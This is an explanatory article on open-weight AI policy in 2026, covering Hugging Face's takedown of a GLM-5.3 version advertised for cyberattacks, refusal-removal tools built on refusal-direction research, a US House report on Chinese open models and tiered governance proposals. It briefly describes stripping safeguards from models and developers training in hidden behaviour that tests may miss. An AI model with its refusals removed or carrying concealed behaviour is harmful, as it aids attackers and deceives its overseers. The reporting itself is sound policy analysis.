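Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or write malicious code. In early October the company took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its maker had advertised for cyberattacks. Other models with similar descriptions stayed up, and the company didn't answer Stokel-Walker's questions about the difference. The policy is hard to apply because a model without refusals isn't necessarily designed for attacks. The developer of one tool for removing safeguards told Stokel-Walker that removing them only "turns a model into an answering machine". Arditi, whose research on the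 refusal direction helped make such tools possible, said he felt torn about them.

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, pointed out that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but he thought that offering everyone models with the safeguards already removed was a different matter. Platforms can influence only whether such models are offered. Taking one down makes it harder for people without much skill to find, but doesn't affect copies already downloaded.

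### Rules in the United States and China

In August 2026 the US government introduced a voluntary framework under which the main developers have new models checked for safety before release. 商傳媒 reports that the framework doesn't apply to open models, and that no federal policy requires developers to include any particular safeguard. Some federal agencies restrict the use of certain Chinese AI platforms, but private companies can legally adopt them, as CDO Magazine noted in July.

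The most detailed American response came on 20 November 2026, when the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published the results of a seven-month investigation. They found that American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the leading American ones. Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families and estimated that replacing one of the models could take six months.

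The chairs compare Chinese open-weight models to Huawei's network equipment, which the US government later paid billions of dollars to remove. An AI model would be harder to trace, because people can adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. According to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, the report recommends barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. It also calls for American open models that can compete on price.

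These proposals mostly address dependence on China. A ban that applies to federal contractors would not stop an attacker who downloads the weights, who could remove the refusals from an American open model as easily as from a Chinese one. An American model would reduce the risk that a developer had deliberately trained in hidden behaviour, which the chairs warn ordinary tests may miss.

China may restrict open-weight models before the United States does. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes an emerging policy under which developers could freely release models with basic abilities, would need a security review for frontier models, and would have to keep the most sensitive ones inside the country. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends a tiered approach on safety grounds, with the degree of openness depending on a rigorous risk assessment.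 It found that none of the jurisdictions it reviewed had a commonly adopted standard for deciding when to release an advanced model openly.

### The case for open release in 2026

Defenders of open weights can point to benefits that were mostly predictions when Meta argued for open release in 2023. According to the AI Security Institute, companies can build on a model that no provider can alter or withdraw, and researchers can do safety work that requires access to the weights, including some of the institute's own work. Airbnb runs its Qwen models on servers in the United States, and even the House chairs accept that this greatly reduces the risk of sending customer data to China.

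Tampering can also improve a model. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reports that the San Francisco company CTGT undid political censorship that Chinese developers had trained into their models. Censorship and safety refusals are both trained behaviours, so a method that protects refusals against changes to the weights might well protect censorship too. It could also make other unwanted behaviour harder for users to remove.

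The argument about cyberattacks depends on evidence of actual harm. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, observed on 6 October 2026 that no one had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 more than a month after the release of its weights. Blanco reports that Lambert considers this a reason to doubt calls for a ban. Fasano and colleagues, who think the release significantly helped malicious actors, acknowledge that the model's abilities can also help defenders secure their systems.

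Other open models have appeared in serious attacks. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October, reportedly using a Chinese open-source tool running on a DeepSeek model. This makes a quiet first month for GLM-5.3 less reassuring, though it doesn't contradict Lambert's observation about that model. Investigators need time to trace an attack to a particular model, and no provider has records of what someone does with a downloaded copy.

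Tom Uren instead argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026) that if open models reach the same abilities within months, preparing for attackers who have those models matters more than arguing over who may use the strongest hosted ones. On that view, defenders can use the months before a restricted model has an open equivalent to repair software. Anthropic used its restricted release this way, and says that the defenders it gave access to found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Such repairs protect against attackers whichever model they use, but no comparable repair protects against a model that explains how to make a weapon.
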